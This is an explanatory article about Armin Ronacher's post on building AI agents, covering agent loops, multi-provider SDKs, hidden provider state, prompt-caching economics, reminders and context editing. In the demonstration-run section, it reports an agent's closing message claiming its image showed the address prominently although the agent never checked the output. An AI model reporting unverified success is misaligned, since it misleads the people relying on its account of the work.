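# Armin Ronacher's "Agent Design Is Still Hard": what it reports about building reliable agents

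## What is the post, and what kind of agent does it describe?

*Agent Design Is Still Hard* is a blog post that the Austrian programmer Armin Ronacher published on 21 November 2025. It is about building agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools until it stops. Ronacher had spent several months building agents at his own start-up and found the work still messy. Ready-made agent libraries hindered his team. He preferred to manage by hand what the model company stores for reuse between calls. Reminding the model of things during a run mattered more than he had expected, and the best model depended on the job. He found testing the hardest problem, and his team had not tried any solution that convinced them.

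Programmers know Ronacher mainly as the creator of Flask, a popular Python web framework. He later spent ten years at Sentry, which makes software that collects error reports from other companies' programs, and announced his departure at the end of March 2025 in *I'm Leaving Sentry* (2025). He and Colin Daymond Hanna founded Earendil the same year, according to the profile *Earendil* by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Earendil is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose besides profit. Ronacher wrote in *Colin and Earendil* (2026) that its charter includes strengthening human agency. In The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast episode *Python, Go, Rust, TypeScript and AI with Armin Ronacher* (2025), released six weeks before the post, he said that the company was two founders who had just started hiring, and that a big part of his own work was parsing emails.

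Ronacher calls agent design "still hard" even though a basic agent is easy to write. Two weeks before his post, the programmer Simon Willison, in *You should write an agent* (2025), agreed with another programmer, Thomas Ptacek, about how little it takes. Willison called a simple agent the new "hello world" of AI engineering, meaning the exercise a beginner does first. Ronacher also describes the basic design as just a loop, and the difficulties he reports come from what surrounds it.

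### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. Companies such as Anthropic and Google run large models on their own servers, and a builder's program sends text to a model over the internet and gets its output back. In the simplest setup, the model retains nothing between requests, so each request must contain everything that should influence the output. Builders call this text the context. It consists of the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

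A model on its own can only output text. To let it act, the builder adds a description of a tool to the context, including the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model can then output a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. For example, it might call a tool named getWeather with the argument "Boston". An ordinary program carries out the request by running the matching function. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may output another tool call or a plain answer. This cycle is called the agent loop. The harness is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and stores the conversation.

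A harness normally reaches the model company's servers through an SDK (software development kit), a library of code for calling models. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one for their own models. Higher-level SDKs, such as the Vercel AI SDK, try to support many companies' models through one interface.

*Absurd Workflows* (Ronacher, 2025), published earlier in November, shows a loop of about a dozen lines, plus a helper function that calls the model and runs the tools. The message list starts with only the user's prompt. Each pass sends the list to the model, runs any tools the model requests and appends the new messages. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, or after twenty passes. Neither condition tests whether the task is done, so the harness can't distinguish an agent that gave up early from one that finished unless the builder adds a check.

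Ronacher is uneasy about calling such a program an "agent". In *A Year Of Vibes* (2025), written a month after the post, he argued that agency and responsibility should remain with humans, but conceded that he had no better term.

### One task, turn by turn

*Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code* (Ronacher, 2025), published a month before the post, presents a small demonstration agent and the log of one run. The task was to find the current IP address (the number that identifies a computer on a network) and make a picture of it. In the log, the model uses a single tool, which runs whatever Python code the model writes.

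On the first turn, the model wrote a few lines of code to open a file named "current-ip" and print its contents. The harness ran the code and got back 255.255.255.255, which is presumably a placeholder, since no ordinary machine can have that address. The code and its output went into the context.

On the second turn, with the address now in its context, the model wrote a much longer program to draw the number in a coloured box with decoration around it. The program used matplotlib, a charting library, and crashed because the library tried to load a component that needs a web page to draw on, which the environment didn't have. The harness treated the crash like any other result, adding the full error report to the context and calling the model again.

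On the third turn the model switched to Pillow, a simpler image library. The new program read the address again, drew the picture and saved it as a file. The model's next output was a cheerful closing message with no tool call, so the loop ended.

After the crash, the model tried another library based only on the error report. Nobody had programmed this recovery, and such behavior is much of the appeal of agents. But the failed program and its long error report stayed in the context and were sent to the model again with every later call, though this hardly matters in a run of four steps.

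The closing message describes the address as prominently displayed in the centre of the picture, but nothing in the run compared that description with the picture. The program in the third turn was written to try to load large fonts and, if it could not, to use a default font without reporting the change. The log doesn't show which happened, and the model never opened the picture to check. The harness had confirmed only that the code ran without an error.

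### An agent that answers by email

The demonstration is a toy version of what Ronacher was building at Earendil, where he was applying the same idea to agents for non-programming tasks. He had explained part of the reasoning in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (August 2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools, and builders often use it to give a model many of them. Ronacher proposed a single tool that accepts program code. The agent writes code for the job at hand and doesn't need it afterwards. Models write code well, including code that uses established Python libraries for PDFs, Word documents and images, so one code tool can replace dozens of specialized ones.

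Running code that a model has just written is risky, so the October design runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox is Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, which lets programs run in isolation inside a web browser. The code has no network access, but it has a virtual file system that it can use like ordinary files and folders, while the harness intercepts every read and write. When the model's code opened the "current-ip" file in the demonstration, for example, a program outside the sandbox made a web request and returned the answer as the file's contents. A builder can therefore make some resources readable and others writable, and block access to everything else. Ronacher chose files because models already know so much about how file systems work.

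The agent in the November post also works mostly by writing and running code over a virtual file system. Unlike the familiar chatbot, it has no chat session. The model's intermediate messages usually stay hidden, and the agent communicates with people through one tool, the output tool, which in Ronacher's case sends an email. A prompt specifies when the model should use it.

This makes mistakes harder to catch, because the recipient of an email sees only the result and has to trust that the hidden steps were sound, whereas someone chatting with a model can see a wrong turn as it happens and object. The final message also depends on a tool call that the model may word badly or leave out, and both happened to Ronacher's team.

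Work of this kind can take a long time, and a server may crash or restart in the middle. Ronacher therefore wrote Absurd, a small system that saves the result of each pass through the loop in a database. He explained in *Absurd In Production* (2026) that if the process crashes on the seventh pass, Absurd loads the results of the first six and continues from there. This matters because a model may well produce something different if it runs again on the same input.

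### Dead ends

Ronacher's main rule for tools is that an agent should have no dead ends, which he defines as points from which the task can continue only inside one particular tool that the builder made. His example is a tool that generates an image and can pass it to just one other tool. If the task then requires putting several such images in a zip archive, the code tool could build the archive in a line or two, but it can't access the images.

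The solution is for the image tool to save its picture in the same virtual file system that the code tool uses, and to return the file's path. Files also need to pass from the code tool, which Ronacher calls ExecuteCode, to RunInference, a tool that makes a separate call to a model. For example, the agent may use code to unpack an archive of images, have a model describe each image, and then use code again to process the descriptions. RunInference must therefore accept a path to a file that ExecuteCode has written. The same applies to subagents, which are separate agent loops, each with its own context, that do one subtask and report back.

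Passing large data through the context instead is impractical. A one-megabyte image written out as text is more than a million characters long, and the model would have to reproduce them all correctly in its next tool call, whereas a file path is only about twenty characters.

More generally, the rule helps because an agent's builder does not know the order of steps in advance; the model picks it during the run. In ordinary software, the programmer sets the order and can build a hand-off for each pair of steps that meet. Six tools that hand data directly to one another would need up to thirty one-way connections to cover every order. With a shared file system, each tool only needs to read from it and write to it. The drawbacks are that the builder has to write every tool to work with file paths, and that all later steps can read a damaged file left by an earlier one.

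### One team's experience

Ronacher bases these claims on his own small team's experience. He gives no success rates, costs or number of runs, and he does not compare models or libraries on the same set of tasks. He also does not say what the agent did for its users, so readers cannot judge how hard its work was. He is open about the limits of what he knows and says when he is only guessing at a cause. He asks anyone who thinks he is wrong about the libraries to write to him, and he would like to hear from anyone who has managed to remove old material from the context during a run, which his team had mostly failed to do.

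How much this matters depends on the claim. One team that keeps running into the problem is enough to establish that a library can corrupt a conversation's history. Readers can check the design argument about dead ends by reasoning through how tools exchange data. But Ronacher also calls Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet the best tool callers available, and that comparison needs tests. He conceded roughly this in *A Year Of Vibes*, where he wrote that he had only "vibes" to support his preference for Claude, and that the friend who first got him hooked on it had since moved happily to a rival, OpenAI's Codex. The ranking also dates from November 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones he compared.

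In the same December essay, he warned that many people with public opinions about these tools have a financial interest in one of them. When he wrote the November post, he was a customer of the libraries and models he was judging. According to AI Engineer, Earendil acquired Pi, an open-source coding agent and harness, in 2026, so he has since written about harnesses as the co-founder of a company that owns one.

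Willison summarised the post two days later in *Agent design is still hard* (2025) and called it a cornucopia of lessons. He maintains a library for calling models, which he said was itself edging into agent territory, but he passed on Ronacher's advice against such libraries without objection. The term "reinforcement", Ronacher's name for the reminders, was new to him. Ronacher had called testing the hardest problem in building agents, and Willison called it the hardest in AI engineering altogether. His agreement carries some weight because he is an experienced builder, but he added no measurements of his own. He also pointed his readers to a follow-up in which Ronacher argued that the model companies' interfaces hide too much from the people who build on them.

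## Why did the agent SDKs not hide the differences between models?

An SDK that covers many companies' models is meant to let a builder write an agent once and switch models later by changing a line. Ronacher's team used only the provider layer of the Vercel AI SDK, which translates a common message format into each company's own, and wrote the agent loop itself. Ronacher reported that the team would not make even this limited choice again. He objected that models differ in ways that affect the design of the whole agent, such as how the builder controls caching, how much reminding the model needs, and which tools run on the provider's own servers. He found no fault with the Vercel SDK itself, but he thought nobody had yet found the right common interface. A team that adopts one may therefore have to work around somebody else's guesses, while the provider's own SDK leaves the team in control.

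Ronacher reports that Anthropic's web search tool "routinely destroys the message history" when used through the Vercel SDK, and that his team had not fully worked out why. He also found cache control much easier and error messages clearer in Anthropic's own SDK.

### How a web search can damage a conversation

Normally the harness runs a tool and adds the result to the conversation as a separate message. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, the documentation of another multi-provider library, explains that a provider-side tool such as Anthropic's web search runs on the provider's servers, and its result arrives inside the model's own turn. The harness must still store that result and send it back with the next request, and a library built around ordinary tool calls can easily lose it.

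Several SDKs dropped the results of server tools such as search from the conversation history. In April 2026, vvlrff (2026), a contributor to the agent library AG2, described how AG2 did this silently. On the next request, the model had no record of its own search, so it might invent what it had found or search again, or the request might fail because the returned message no longer matched the original. TanStack had the same fault with Anthropic's search. Agno's *Keep Claude on track across multi-turn conversations with server tool results* (2026) reports the fault in the Agno framework too.

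Vercel's users had related problems. michaelfuest's *webSearch_20250305 with streamText throws "BaseError"* reports that Anthropic's search failed every time in version 5 of the SDK when the output was streamed. A separate Vercel package for long-running agents tried to run the providers' search tools on the builder's own machine until pranaygp's *fix(@workflow/ai): support provider-executed tools (AI SDK v6)* (2026) corrected this in January. Ronacher never established which fault his team had hit, but the problems were clearly not limited to his team's code.

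### What Vercel has changed

Vercel has since rebuilt much of the SDK. Vercel's *AI SDK 7*, the announcement of the June 2026 version, says the library keeps provider-specific data across turns and tool calls. Losing this kind of data breaks a history, so Ronacher's bug is probably fixed, though the announcement does not mention it. In a smaller improvement to caching, the SDK now reports the tokens that Anthropic writes to its cache in the same fields as other usage. It also now treats a reply that breaks off early as an error, but this does not show whether its error messages are as clear as Anthropic's.

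Some differences remain visible through the common interface. A builder can now use a single option to set how much a model reasons for about ten providers, but Vercel warns that the exact behaviour varies by provider. The SDK's documentation still lists separate options for Anthropic's models.

The new version can also wrap a complete harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that a builder's program can call it like any other agent. This addresses Ronacher's problem in a different way, because the builder can use a loop already adapted to a particular model instead of needing one that suits every model.

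### The models of November 2025

Ronacher's choice of models shows why he wanted that control. He used Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, his favourite tool callers, for the main loop. His team had had little success with OpenAI's GPT models there. He used Google's Gemini 2.5 to summarize long documents, read PDFs and extract information from images, partly because Sonnet tended to trip a safety filter on images.

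A lower price per token did not necessarily make a model cheaper to use, because a model that calls tools well finishes in fewer tokens. For instance, a model that costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens costs 50% more for the same job.

These preferences are now out of date. *Better Models* (Willison, 2026) relays Ronacher's finding that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields when they call one particular editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. Meanwhile, his company, Earendil, has started using GPT models in its work. A demonstration in its *Pi 1.0* (2026) has Claude Opus plan a programming task and a GPT model carry it out. The demonstration does not compare the models, and it involves programming rather than the email work Ronacher described in 2025. Still, a team that had built its agent around one company's models would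 have found it harder to start using another's.

In his slides for *Leaning In to Find Out*, a talk in March, Ronacher (2026) pointed out that builders rarely know what a provider has optimized a model for. They have to work this out from its behaviour, and the next model may behave differently.

### Hidden state

*LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025), published the day after the post, gives a deeper explanation of why a common interface is hard to build. If a builder runs an open model on their own computer, the whole conversation is in that computer's memory as tokens, along with the intermediate results the model has computed from them, and the builder can access all of it. With a commercial provider, the builder sends structured messages, and the provider converts them into tokens. The provider also adds tokens that the builder never sees, including some that mark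 who is speaking and others that describe the tools in a format private to each company.

Providers also hide some of what the model produces. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some companies hide it to prevent others from training rival models on it. Search results may be hidden too. The builder instead gets an encrypted block of data, which must go back to the provider for the conversation to continue. An SDK that translates visible messages between companies' formats can't translate this data, because only the company that produced it can read it. Ronacher thought this hidden state was the hardest part of unifying the interfaces.

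He compared two ways of handling the conversation. In the older one, the builder keeps the history and resends all of it on every turn. If each of *n* turns adds *k* tokens, the builder sends *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a turn, twenty turns come to 210,000 tokens and forty turns to 820,000, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the traffic. (Caching makes the repeated part cheaper to process.)

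OpenAI's newer Responses API can store the history on OpenAI's servers instead, so the builder sends only what is new. But each side then has a record, and the two records can differ. Ronacher had seen such conversations get stuck in ways he could not repair. He could not tell what would happen if the connection failed after only one side had recorded a turn. If OpenAI deleted its copy, the builder could not rebuild the conversation.

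Ronacher suggested learning from "local-first" software, which keeps the main copy of users' data on their own devices and reconciles the copies later. Its designers separate the authoritative record from anything a program can recompute. He did not claim to know what a model interface based on these ideas would look like.

### Zechner's reply

Mario Zechner, a developer and friend of Ronacher's, replied the same day with *Armin is wrong and here's why* (Zechner, 2025), which argues that messages are not a layer that conceals something simpler. Companies train their models on conversations in a fixed format with marked turns for the system, the user and the assistant. Zechner showed that the format that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, uses looks much like the messages a builder sends. Anyone who fed tokens to the model directly would have to reproduce that format.

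He also thought the blobs were mostly harmless. A harness can treat a blob the way a browser treats a cookie that the page's own code can't read, storing it and returning it with each request. The builder still has a complete record of everything they could see or change, and only has to append what arrives and send it back. A builder who switches providers must drop the old provider's blobs and reformat the rest. Some loss is unavoidable even with local-first methods, because competing companies have no reason to read each other's hidden data.

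The growing traffic did not worry him much, because text is small compared with images and other attachments, which builders can upload once and refer to later. He agreed with Ronacher about the Responses API, but noted that builders can turn off its storage and keep the history themselves.

Zechner worried about a problem that Ronacher had not mentioned. Some providers give the model a virtual machine on their servers, where it can create files and change settings over many turns, and the builder has no good way to copy all of that. An agent can probably continue without its hidden reasoning, but it loses its work if the machine disappears. Zechner advised builders to run these machines themselves and to keep anything that matters for correctness or recovery on their own systems.

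Zechner has the stronger argument about the remedy. Local-first methods are useful when several parties change the same data independently, but here the builder can edit only the copy it holds. Abolishing messages would not reveal any hidden data either. His cookie comparison has also proved to be good engineering advice, since TanStack fixed its search bug by storing Anthropic's raw result and sending it back unchanged.

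But Ronacher makes the blobs sound easier to handle than they were. Returning one unchanged, like a cookie, is simple for a program that talks to a single provider. A multi-provider SDK has to rewrite messages, and the faults of 2026 show that data was often lost in the process. The loss can matter even when the builder could never read the data. When AG2 dropped the search results, the model could no longer see the evidence for its earlier answers. Ronacher's account of the problem therefore holds up better than his solution. His warning about provider-run machines also holds up, and his November design already followed it by keeping the agent's code and files in a sandbox that his own team controlled.

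### Should builders simply wait?

In a discussion of the post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter raised a broader objection. He had founded a company in the field about two years earlier, and he argued that most of these techniques patch weaknesses that better models or services will soon remove, so it is often better to do nothing. Years before, his team had spent three months working out how to encrypt disks on Amazon's cloud, and then Amazon offered encryption at the click of a button.

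Others have noted that when models could take in only 4,000 tokens, builders worked hard on cutting documents into pieces, and much of that work lost its value as the limit rose to 256,000. The programmer Sean Goedecke expected that an agent's harness would have to delete mistakes from the context, but later found that smarter models do better when the mistakes are left in.

The replies were less resigned. One builder had written his own context editing four months before, and Anthropic had since released something similar. He did not regret the work because it had taken only half a day, and his version suited his product better and also ran on other companies' models. Another commenter's rule was to build whatever is central to the product without waiting and leave the rest alone. The lead developer of an agent framework added that builders will keep using weaker models to save money or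 protect privacy, so the workarounds will remain useful.

Waiting would have helped in part. Library authors repaired several of the search faults within months, and Vercel now offers agents that survive a restart, which Ronacher had built for himself in November 2025. But the objection confuses weaknesses of the models with weaknesses of the interfaces. A better model can't recover a search result that the harness has thrown away, and hidden state persists because providers want it hidden. Given the half-day and the three months, it seems more useful to ask how much work a workaround takes and whether the product can run without it than to follow a general rule about waiting. A product can't run with a broken conversation history, so its developers can't wait for someone else to fix that. Ronacher's own advice was provisional, as he would avoid a general abstraction only until things had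 settled down.

### Pi, and a framework of his own

Zechner was then writing Pi, the harness that Earendil later acquired. Eight days after the dispute, Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, reported that a library needs to support only four interfaces to reach almost any model, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. Most other companies imitate OpenAI's older interface, with small deviations that he had to handle case by case. When a user switches from Claude to a GPT model mid-conversation, Pi turns Claude's visible reasoning into ordinary labelled text. Zechner called such transfers a best effort and his abstraction leaky, and he considered its token counts too unreliable for billing customers. Still, the abstraction had served him well in seven production projects. He built it directly on the providers' SDKs and said Ronacher's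 account of the Vercel SDK matched his own experience.

Ronacher soon used Pi for almost all his programming. Ronacher (2026), in *Pi*, credited part of its success to its library not relying heavily on features that only one provider offers and that don't carry over when a conversation moves to another. Zechner joined Earendil in April 2026 and brought Pi with him. The core of Pi remains free for anyone to copy, change and sell, according to Zechner (2026), in *I've sold out*. He also recalled Earendil's earlier email agent, Elwing, which is probably the agent in the November post. Ronacher and his co-founder, Colin Daymond Hanna, each made their own version of it. Hanna's began to malfunction in a long conversation meant to test its limits, and it no longer runs. AI Engineer's *The Friction Is Your Judgment* describes Earendil's present assistant, Lefos, which works through email and Telegram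 and runs on Pi.

On 1 October 2026 the company released Pi 1.0, which runs models from every major provider, and an experimental companion for long-running agents. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) presents the companion as a framework for building any kind of agent. The framework uses the same provider library as Pi, saves a checkpoint after each step, and stores the conversation in a database or file that the builder controls. Tools that need files or a command line get them from an environment the builder chooses, such as a laptop, a remote machine or a sandbox. This design is close to what Zechner recommended in November 2025, and it avoids the dependence on provider-run machines that he warned about.

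Earendil advised against general abstractions but now publishes one. It built on the providers' own interfaces, kept the history on its side and wrote its own loop, which confirms its advice about control. But publishing a shared abstraction counts against the broader suggestion that builders should do without one altogether, at least for those whose agents can forgo features that only one provider offers. Pi still doesn't hide all the differences between models, since version 1.0 adds a way to keep caches alive that works only for Anthropic's models.

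Somewhat like the commenter, Earendil now also waits until a new technique has proved itself before considering it for Pi. Version 1.0 supports MCP, which Pi had left out on principle in January. Pi Durable is at least small enough for a builder starting now to inspect, at about 15,000 lines of code without its tests. But Earendil and Vercel are each describing their own product, and neither company's announcement includes a comparison of the same agent built on its framework and on a provider's own SDK.

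## How do caching and context management keep a long run cheap and on course?

With any library, the agent loop resends the whole conversation on every turn, so most of the input in a long run is text the model has already processed. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reported that Manus, a general-purpose agent he helped build, takes in about 100 tokens for each one it produces and needs around 50 tool calls for a typical task. Prompt caching makes this resending affordable. Ronacher's post also covers what to add to the context during a run and what to keep out of it, because caching doesn't stop an agent from losing track of its goal or repeating a mistake.

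### How prompt caching works

A model has to process every token in its context before it can produce the next one. For each token, it computes intermediate values, which OpenAI calls key-value states, and reuses them as it continues. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the provider can save the states for that text during the first request and load them for the second. The model then only has to process the new text, so it starts answering sooner, and the provider charges less for the loaded tokens.

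The beginnings must match exactly, because a single changed token makes the saved states useless from that point on, even if all the later text is the same. Anthropic puts the tool descriptions first, then the system prompt (the builder's standing instructions) and then the messages, so a builder who rewords one tool description loses the entire cache. Ji warned about two less obvious mistakes. One is putting the current time, to the second, at the start of the system prompt. The other is relying on a programming language that does not always write the fields of a data structure in the same order.

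Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the run takes 30 turns. The first request contains 10,000 tokens and the last 39,000, and all 30 requests total 735,000 input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, saving a token to the cache costs 1.25 times as much as an ordinary input token, and reading it back costs 0.1 times as much on most models. The provider saves each of the 39,000 different tokens once, for the price of 48,750 ordinary input tokens, and reads the other 696,000 from the cache, for the price of 69,600. The total is the price of 118,350 ordinary input tokens, or 16% of the price without caching.

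If the system prompt began with a timestamp, no request would match the cache. With the same cache settings, the builder would pay the higher write price for all 735,000 tokens, or 918,750 units, more than the run would cost without caching.

Cache reads are even cheaper on some newer models. They cost 0.05 units on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which lowers the example's total to 83,550 units, and 0.025 units on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which lowers it to 66,150.

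### Ronacher's cache points

When Ronacher wrote his post, developers using Anthropic's models had to mark each cache point by hand. His agent has one after the system prompt, which lets different conversations share the same cached instructions. Two more start near the beginning of the conversation. The last one moves forward as the conversation grows and saves the newest messages, so the next turn can read everything before it from the cache.

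Since the instructions and tools must now stay the same, the agent gets changing information, such as the current time, in a later message.

Ronacher at first found setting cache points by hand "pretty dumb" and wondered why the platform didn't do it for him. He came to prefer it because he could predict what would be cached and therefore what a run would cost, whereas he had found caching on other platforms inconsistent. Explicit cache points also made it easier to edit the context during a run, or to split a conversation and continue it in two directions at once, with both branches reusing the same cached beginning.

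The cost also depends on the time between turns. Anthropic deletes a saved beginning after five minutes without use. If the cache in the example expired before turn 21, all 30,000 tokens would have to be saved again, and that turn would cost 37,500 units instead of 4,150. An agent that works by email can easily wait that long for a reply. Anthropic also offers a one-hour lifetime with writes at 2 units per token, which would add 29,250 units to the whole run, slightly less than that one lapse would add. The cache warming in Pi 1.0 addresses the same problem.

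The two providers' caching options have since become more similar. Anthropic now offers automatic caching, where a single setting keeps a cache point at the end of the conversation. Builders can combine it with their own cache points, up to four in total. OpenAI, which used to offer only automatic caching, has supported explicit cache points since GPT-5.6. It has also adopted the write price of 1.25 units, and cached content lasts at least 30 minutes. Reads cost 0.1 units on most of these models and 0.05 on the GPT-6.2 models.

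Google Cloud caches automatically and charges 90% less for tokens it finds in the cache, but according to Google's *Context caching*, these savings are not guaranteed. To get a guaranteed discount, a builder has to create a cache explicitly and pay Google Cloud to store it.

Automatic caching suits a conversation that only grows at the end, but it can fail on other patterns. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that requests with a long shared beginning and a different question at the end got no benefit from the cache. Under OpenAI's current rules, automatic mode places the cache point at the end of the latest message, after the part that changes, which may explain the failure. A builder can fix this by marking the end of the shared part, which is the kind of control Ronacher wanted.

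### Does explicit control save more money?

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much caching saves in an agent that answered difficult research questions by searching the web repeatedly. The agent had a 10,000-token system prompt. They ran 40 sessions for each model under each of four conditions. In the baseline, a random identifier at the start of the prompt prevented any cache match. The other three conditions let the provider cache the full context, only the system prompt, or everything except the tool results.

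| Saving compared with no caching | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 79.3% | 77.8% | 38.3% | 47.8% |
| System prompt only | 81.4% | 78.5% | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| All but tool results | 79.6% | 78.1% | 27.8% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.2 saved about 80% with OpenAI's automatic caching, as much as Claude did with explicit cache points. This weakens part of Ronacher's case for explicit caching, since builders on OpenAI's platform lost nothing on average by leaving caching to the provider. But he had praised explicit caching mainly for making costs predictable, and average savings are weak evidence about predictability.

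Gemini's result fits his complaint better. Google's discount on cached tokens was 90%, the same as OpenAI's for GPT-5.2, yet the saving was only about half as large. Cache misses are a likely reason, though longer answers would also have reduced the percentage saved. GPT-4o's discount was only 50%, so its saving was close to the maximum possible.

Caching the conversation as well as the system prompt made almost no difference to cost, because the system prompt was by far the larger part of what this agent sent. In the 30-turn example, however, caching only the first 10,000 tokens would save 35%, compared with 84% for caching everything. Lumer and colleagues recommend caching only stable content, partly because full caching made GPT-4o 9% slower to start answering, while caching only the system prompt made it 31% faster. Following that advice would be expensive for an agent whose conversation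 grows long.

Extra turns still add to the cost with caching, so Ronacher's warning about cheap models still applies. If the run in the example took 60 turns instead of 30, its input would cost 316,350 units, or 2.7 times as much, because the model rereads a longer history on each added turn. A model at half the price per token that needed twice as many turns would therefore cost a third more for the same task.

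### Reminders during the run

With a fixed system prompt, Ronacher's team came to rely much more on reinforcement, meaning reminders the harness can add after each tool call. The harness may restate the overall goal and the status of each subtask. When a call fails, it may add a hint on how to make it succeed. If several processes run in parallel, it can report when one changes something relevant. If Ronacher's agent resumes after a crash and the saved data turns out to be damaged, it gets a warning that suggests going back a few steps and redoing the earlier work. All these messages go at the end of the context, so they leave the cache intact.

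Sometimes the agent can supply its own reminder. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a to-do tool that took a list of tasks from the model and returned the same list. Ronacher observed that the tool did nothing else but still kept the agent moving better than a list given only once at the start. Manus does much the same with a to-do file that it rewrites as it completes each step. According to Ji, this moves the plan to the end of the context, where it influences the next output more than it would if fifty tool results came after it. Neither Ji nor Ronacher published a comparison with and without the list.

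Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a controlled test on a much simpler task. A small model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, had to number each record in a long series. With no text added, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before every record, it miscounted in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. When Serval also added a line giving the last correct number before every record, it miscounted in none. With filler of the same length in place of that line, 19 of 20 runs failed, so the benefit did not come from the extra text alone.

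A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave one after the first error in 15 runs. The count recovered for at least five steps in eight of them, but four of those eight later failed again. Some reminders also caused errors. When he repeated the task's rules before every record, the model soon made mistakes in spotting duplicate records in all eight runs on his main machine. It did not make these mistakes that early without the repetition.

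These results support Ronacher's use of reminders about facts the harness can determine with certainty, such as which processes have finished. They give less support to the to-do tool, because it returns whatever the model wrote, whereas Serval's reminder came from a program that always had the right number. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own numbers to a wrong one, and the model continued counting from it in all 20 runs. If an agent ticks off a task it hasn't done, the to-do tool will repeat the error. A larger model with reasoning might notice, but Serval did not test one.

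### Keeping failures out of the context

Agents that write code fail often, and Ronacher describes two ways to keep the failed attempts out of the context. One is to have a subagent handle a task that will probably need several attempts. The subagent reports back only when it has succeeded, perhaps with a short note on what did not work.

The other is context editing, in which the harness or provider removes old material during the run. One difficulty is that each deletion invalidates the cache from that point on, because the text before the rest of the conversation has changed.

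In the running example, suppose a failed attempt takes up 4,000 tokens, starting at token 15,000, and the harness deletes it at turn 21, when the context has reached 30,000 tokens. The first 15,000 tokens still match the cache, but the provider has to cache the 11,000 tokens after the gap, of which only 1,000 are new. Turn 21 then costs 15,250 units instead of 4,150. The deletion costs an extra 11,100 units and saves 400 on every later turn, so on price alone it pays for itself after 28 more turns. A 30-turn run has only nine turns left, so the deletion would add 7,500 units to its total cost. Cheaper caching has weakened the financial case for late deletions, since recovering the cost would take 59 turns with reads at 0.05 units per token and 122 turns at 0.025.

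The calculation also assumes that the cache can still be used up to the cut. Anthropic checks at most 20 blocks back from each cache point, counting a tool call and its result as separate blocks. The 11 turns after the cut contain 22 blocks, so the builder would need to place another cache point near the cut. Otherwise, the cache might match only the system prompt, and the deletion would take 43 turns to pay off.

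The timing of the deletion matters even more. If the harness deleted the same 4,000 tokens at turn 11, directly after the failed attempt ended, all the text after the gap would be new, and the provider would have to cache it anyway. The deletion would therefore cost nothing extra and save money immediately. A builder who wants to remove failures should do so as soon as the agent has got past them, or use a subagent so that no edit is needed.

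Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes the oldest tool results once the context passes a chosen size and leaves a placeholder for each. Clearing results invalidates the cache, so builders can set a minimum amount to clear each time to make that worthwhile. The feature does only part of what Ronacher wanted, because it selects results by age and not by whether the tool call succeeded. For most long conversations, Anthropic now recommends compaction instead, which replaces older material with a summary.

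Editing the context by hand has become harder. On several recent Claude models, changing an earlier turn can invalidate the hidden reasoning in all later turns. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, Anthropic rejects requests that include invalidated reasoning unless the builder has agreed to let Anthropic drop it.

### Do old mistakes cause new ones?

Besides reducing the price, removing failures may help because Ronacher also thought they could harm the rest of the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea by giving models a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models did a single step almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell over successive turns.

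To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone did little to reduce their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even for larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Showing one model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only for tasks in which the older turns don't matter.

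The effect was largely absent in reasoning models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Many of the models that now run agents can reason this way, so the experiment gives weaker support for deleting failures with them than with models that don't reason. The researchers also read records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a mistake may do so for other reasons.

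The Manus team gives the opposite advice. Ji wrote that leaving wrong turns in the context was one of the most effective ways to improve an agent, because a model is less likely to repeat a failed action when the action and the resulting error are still in its context. He based this on his team's experience and gave no figures. Sean Goedecke's later experience with smarter models, mentioned above, also supports this advice.

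The two findings concern different kinds of mistake, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the planted-error experiment, nothing in the history marked the wrong totals as wrong, so the model had no evidence that it should avoid them. A program that crashes, by contrast, leaves an error report. If the harness in Ronacher's demonstration had deleted that report before the next attempt, the model could have tried the same image library again. Ji also warned about unmarked patterns. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it tended to repeat similar actions, so his team added small variations to the context to prevent this.

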